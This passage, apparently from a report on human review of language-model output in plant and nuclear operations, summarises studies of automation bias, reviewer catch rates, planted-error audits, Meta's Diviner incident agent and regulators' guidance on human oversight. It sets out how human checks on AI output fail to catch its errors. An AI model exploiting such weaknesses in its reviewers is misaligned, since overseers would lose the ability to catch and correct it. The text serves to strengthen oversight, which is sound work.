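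The evidence from *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is harder to interpret. Physicians diagnosed patients from hospital records, then tried again after seeing a model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second attempts were usually no better and sometimes worse. The study counts these two outcomes together, so its results don't separate physicians who rightly ignored bad advice from those who were misled by it. The physicians did tend to rate the biased answers less favorably.

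*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the experiment closest to software operations, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An operator who confirms only that T1's 150 cm is within the normal range makes the same mistake.

None of these experiments used live telemetry. The physicians worked from fixed text and could not take new measurements. An operator often can, which might make errors easier to catch, but may also have other alarms to deal with. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how reliably people can identify a model's false statements. It cites a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud division, which it attributes to errors in model-written code, as a sign that human checks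 fail in practice.

### Fewer errors, but fewer caught

A more accurate model gives its reviewers less practice at finding errors and more reason to trust it. The number of errors that get through depends on both the model and the reviewer:

missed errors = errors × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain an error, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. A better model then makes only 10 errors, but the reviewer has become less careful and catches 30%, about the rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment. The last row shows a smaller improvement in the model with the same loss of care:

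| Errors in 1,000 reports | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |

With 10 errors, fewer get through than before, but most of the model's errors go unnoticed. With 20, the plant is worse off than it was with the less accurate model.

This would not show up in the plant's records. If managers count only the errors that reviewers report, they will see the number fall from 40 to 3 and conclude that the model is wrong 0.3% of the time, when the true figure is 1%. They might then cut the time allowed for review.

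Reviewing AI output takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, and reports that errors in AI drafts can take up doctors' time. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

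### Links to the evidence

Showing reviewers why the model reached its conclusion often doesn't help them catch errors when the explanation is only more text. In the US study with the biased model, clinicians scored 11.3 points below their unaided accuracy without explanations and 9.1 points below it with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the study of blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers.

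*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, summarizes earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but help when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to AI as its answers get harder to verify.

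A link to a stored reading should therefore help more than a paragraph of reasoning, because an operator can check "188.8 cm at 14:25" in seconds. None of these experiments tested such links. With the stuck transmitter, a link to the level record would give false reassurance, because the record matches the report. The screen would have to show the flow readings beside the level record, including any the model did not use.

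### Deciding before seeing the answer

Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment of findings important to safety before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research that supports this, in which asking people to decide first reduced their over-reliance.

A recent trial found no such advantage, but it did not test the same thing. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterward. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant, although the group that saw the analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

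The researchers did not deliberately introduce any errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians did with its help, so deferring to it was a good strategy on average. In a plant where the model is right less often than an experienced operator, deferring to it would do harm. Even in this trial, after physicians in the second group saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

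Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' diagnoses influenced the model's. When physicians entered their own three diagnoses first, all three appeared in the model's list in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when the model listed its diagnoses first. An operator who wants a second opinion on T1 should write down their own view but keep it out of the prompt.

### Warning lights

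Reviewers can also get help deciding which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each recommendation, with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

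The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial also cannot show whether the general accuracy figure or the light made the difference. Language models often make the same mistakes as each other, so some wrong answers would get a green light. Reviewers might check those answers less carefully than they would without the light.

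### Planted errors and second reviewers

Planted errors let a plant measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of guessing it. Suppose a supervisor adds 20 errors to a month's reports and the reviewer catches 6 of them, or 30%. If the reviewer also caught 3 real errors, the model probably made about

3 / 0.30 = 10

real errors. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. It is also a rough estimate, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Stein recommends repeating such tests, since a falling catch rate could reveal growing over-reliance that tests of the model alone would miss.

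Planted errors can also be good training. According to Stein, including deliberate automation failures in pilots' training reduces their automation bias more than only warning them that failures are possible. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) raises the "wild idea" of a control-room system that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This would be much safer to try in a simulator than in a running plant, where an operator might act on the bad advice.

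A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If two people each catch 30% of errors independently, both miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so about five of ten errors get through instead of seven. But suppose five of the ten errors are impossible to spot from the screen that both people use, and each person catches 60% of the other five. Each still has a catch rate of 30%, but together they now miss

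5 + 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 5.8

errors. Giving the second reviewer a different source of evidence, such as the flow meters, could catch some of the five that neither would otherwise see.

This calculation also assumes that both people try equally hard. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. In related research, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but not when they were just following a procedure. Stein therefore recommends naming the person responsible for each judgment, and also suggests doing some reviews without AI so that staff keep the skills they need to recognize its mistakes.

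### Diviner: people decide what to fix

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to find the root cause of failures in its recommendation and ranking services. Meta has used it in several thousand incidents. The researchers work for Meta, so this is the company's account of its own system.

In Diviner, a lead agent sends questions to other agents, which query metrics, logs and recent changes. Diviner stores each result with its source, time range and outcome. It treats a search that correctly found nothing as possible evidence, but not a search that timed out. Another agent checks a proposed conclusion against these records before an engineer sees it. If the evidence is incomplete, Diviner can report what it has ruled out or suggest the next test. Diviner only advises, so engineers validate the linked findings and decide whether and how to fix the system.

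After each incident, a language model scored Diviner's investigation against the cause that engineers had recorded. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Its groundedness score, which rates how well the cited evidence supported its claims and reasoning, averaged 80%. This does not mean that 80% of its statements were supported.

Two experts scored a sample of the investigations without seeing the language model's scores, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report how closely the two sets of scores agreed. The recorded causes could also be biased. If engineers accepted a wrong finding from Diviner during an incident and recorded it as the cause, the later scoring would count it as correct.

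When engineers used Diviner, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter in groups that had added their own diagnostic procedures and 0–10% shorter in groups that had not. These figures come from past incidents, which may have differed in difficulty or staffing. A controlled comparison tested the same Claude model on past incidents with and without Diviner's software. The software raised the score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points and halved the time, but made no clear difference to groundedness.

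Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often engineers caught Diviner's wrong findings. The question matters because Diviner gave no useful direction in about 40% of the scored cases, although some of those may have been accurate reports that the evidence was incomplete. Meta has also started running Diviner on early alerts, which gives it a head start of roughly half an hour. This saves time, but engineers may read its diagnosis before forming their own.

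People also control what Diviner learns. Its software proposes changes to the diagnostic procedures, tests them on past incidents, and sends those that pass to the responsible engineers, who accepted 90% of them. The tests may have removed the bad proposals, or the engineers may have approved some without checking them closely.

### The cyber agencies' guidance

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology jointly with two other US agencies and agencies from five other countries. The agencies warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, where "safety" means physical safety, but all the guidance is voluntary. The wording also allows a model that only summarizes readings for an operator, though the agencies recognize that false information can still lead the operator to make an unsafe decision.

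They advise that operators and engineers take part in critical decisions, and that plants limit AI's control over equipment when no person is involved. They are especially cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They also recommend learning when a system is likely to fail and comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

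The agencies also warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, or may misread its output. They recommend training staff to check the output against other sensors and teaching them what to do when it is wrong.

Plants should set performance and safety limits beyond which they return to conventional automation or manual control, and their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. For T1, falling back might mean turning off the assistant and reading the level from the ordinary control screen. The agencies do not set a minimum catch rate for human reviewers, so a plant could follow the advice on human involvement without knowing whether its operators notice errors.

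### Proposals for nuclear plants

Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, proposes first considering where the AI is used in a nuclear plant. The control loop contains everything that directly affects the plant's state in real time, including the operators. AI inside this loop needs much stricter limits than a tool that engineers use to plan maintenance.

One approach is to restrict the AI's inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for exactly the job it does. If it failed, conventional backup systems would deal with the consequences. The plant's safety case would rest on those systems, so the AI would not have to be reliable enough to protect the plant. Argonne's PRO-AID divides the work in a similar way, with physics-based software making the diagnosis and the language model only explaining it.

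Bye compares the 94% accuracy that an AI developer might quote with the failure rate of about one in a million that nuclear process control requires. At 94% accuracy, 60,000 answers in a million are wrong. Human review could not plausibly close that gap, because a reviewer who caught 99% of those errors would still miss 600.

Tools outside the control loop give people more time to check their output, but they can still affect safety. For example, a wrong maintenance recommendation could leave a hidden fault in a pump. A tool that searches reports of past events becomes part of the control loop if the plant later uses it to advise operators during an incident. Bye doubts that human oversight means much if people don't understand what they are overseeing.

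*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for planning the testing of language models for nuclear use. The framework covers four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, evaluators ask whether the developers built the system correctly, whether it works as intended, and how it compares with other versions or models. They can answer each question with automated tests, human review or both, which gives 24 types of evaluation.

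Before an assistant that reports on T1 is deployed, an automated test could run it on past readings with known answers. Operators could then try it on their actual tasks, and later audits could examine how they use it. Planted errors would fit well into those audits. GAINE helps developers choose the type of evaluation, but it does not yet recommend specific tests.

Another team at the laboratory is studying operators' trust in language models. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, consider a chat interface that would let operators ask about a plant's current condition instead of collecting sensor readings themselves. They reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI, and concluded that nobody had studied how the particular risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in language models. In June 2025, they were running experiments on whether color-coding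 a model's answers changes how much people trust them and where they look on the screen.
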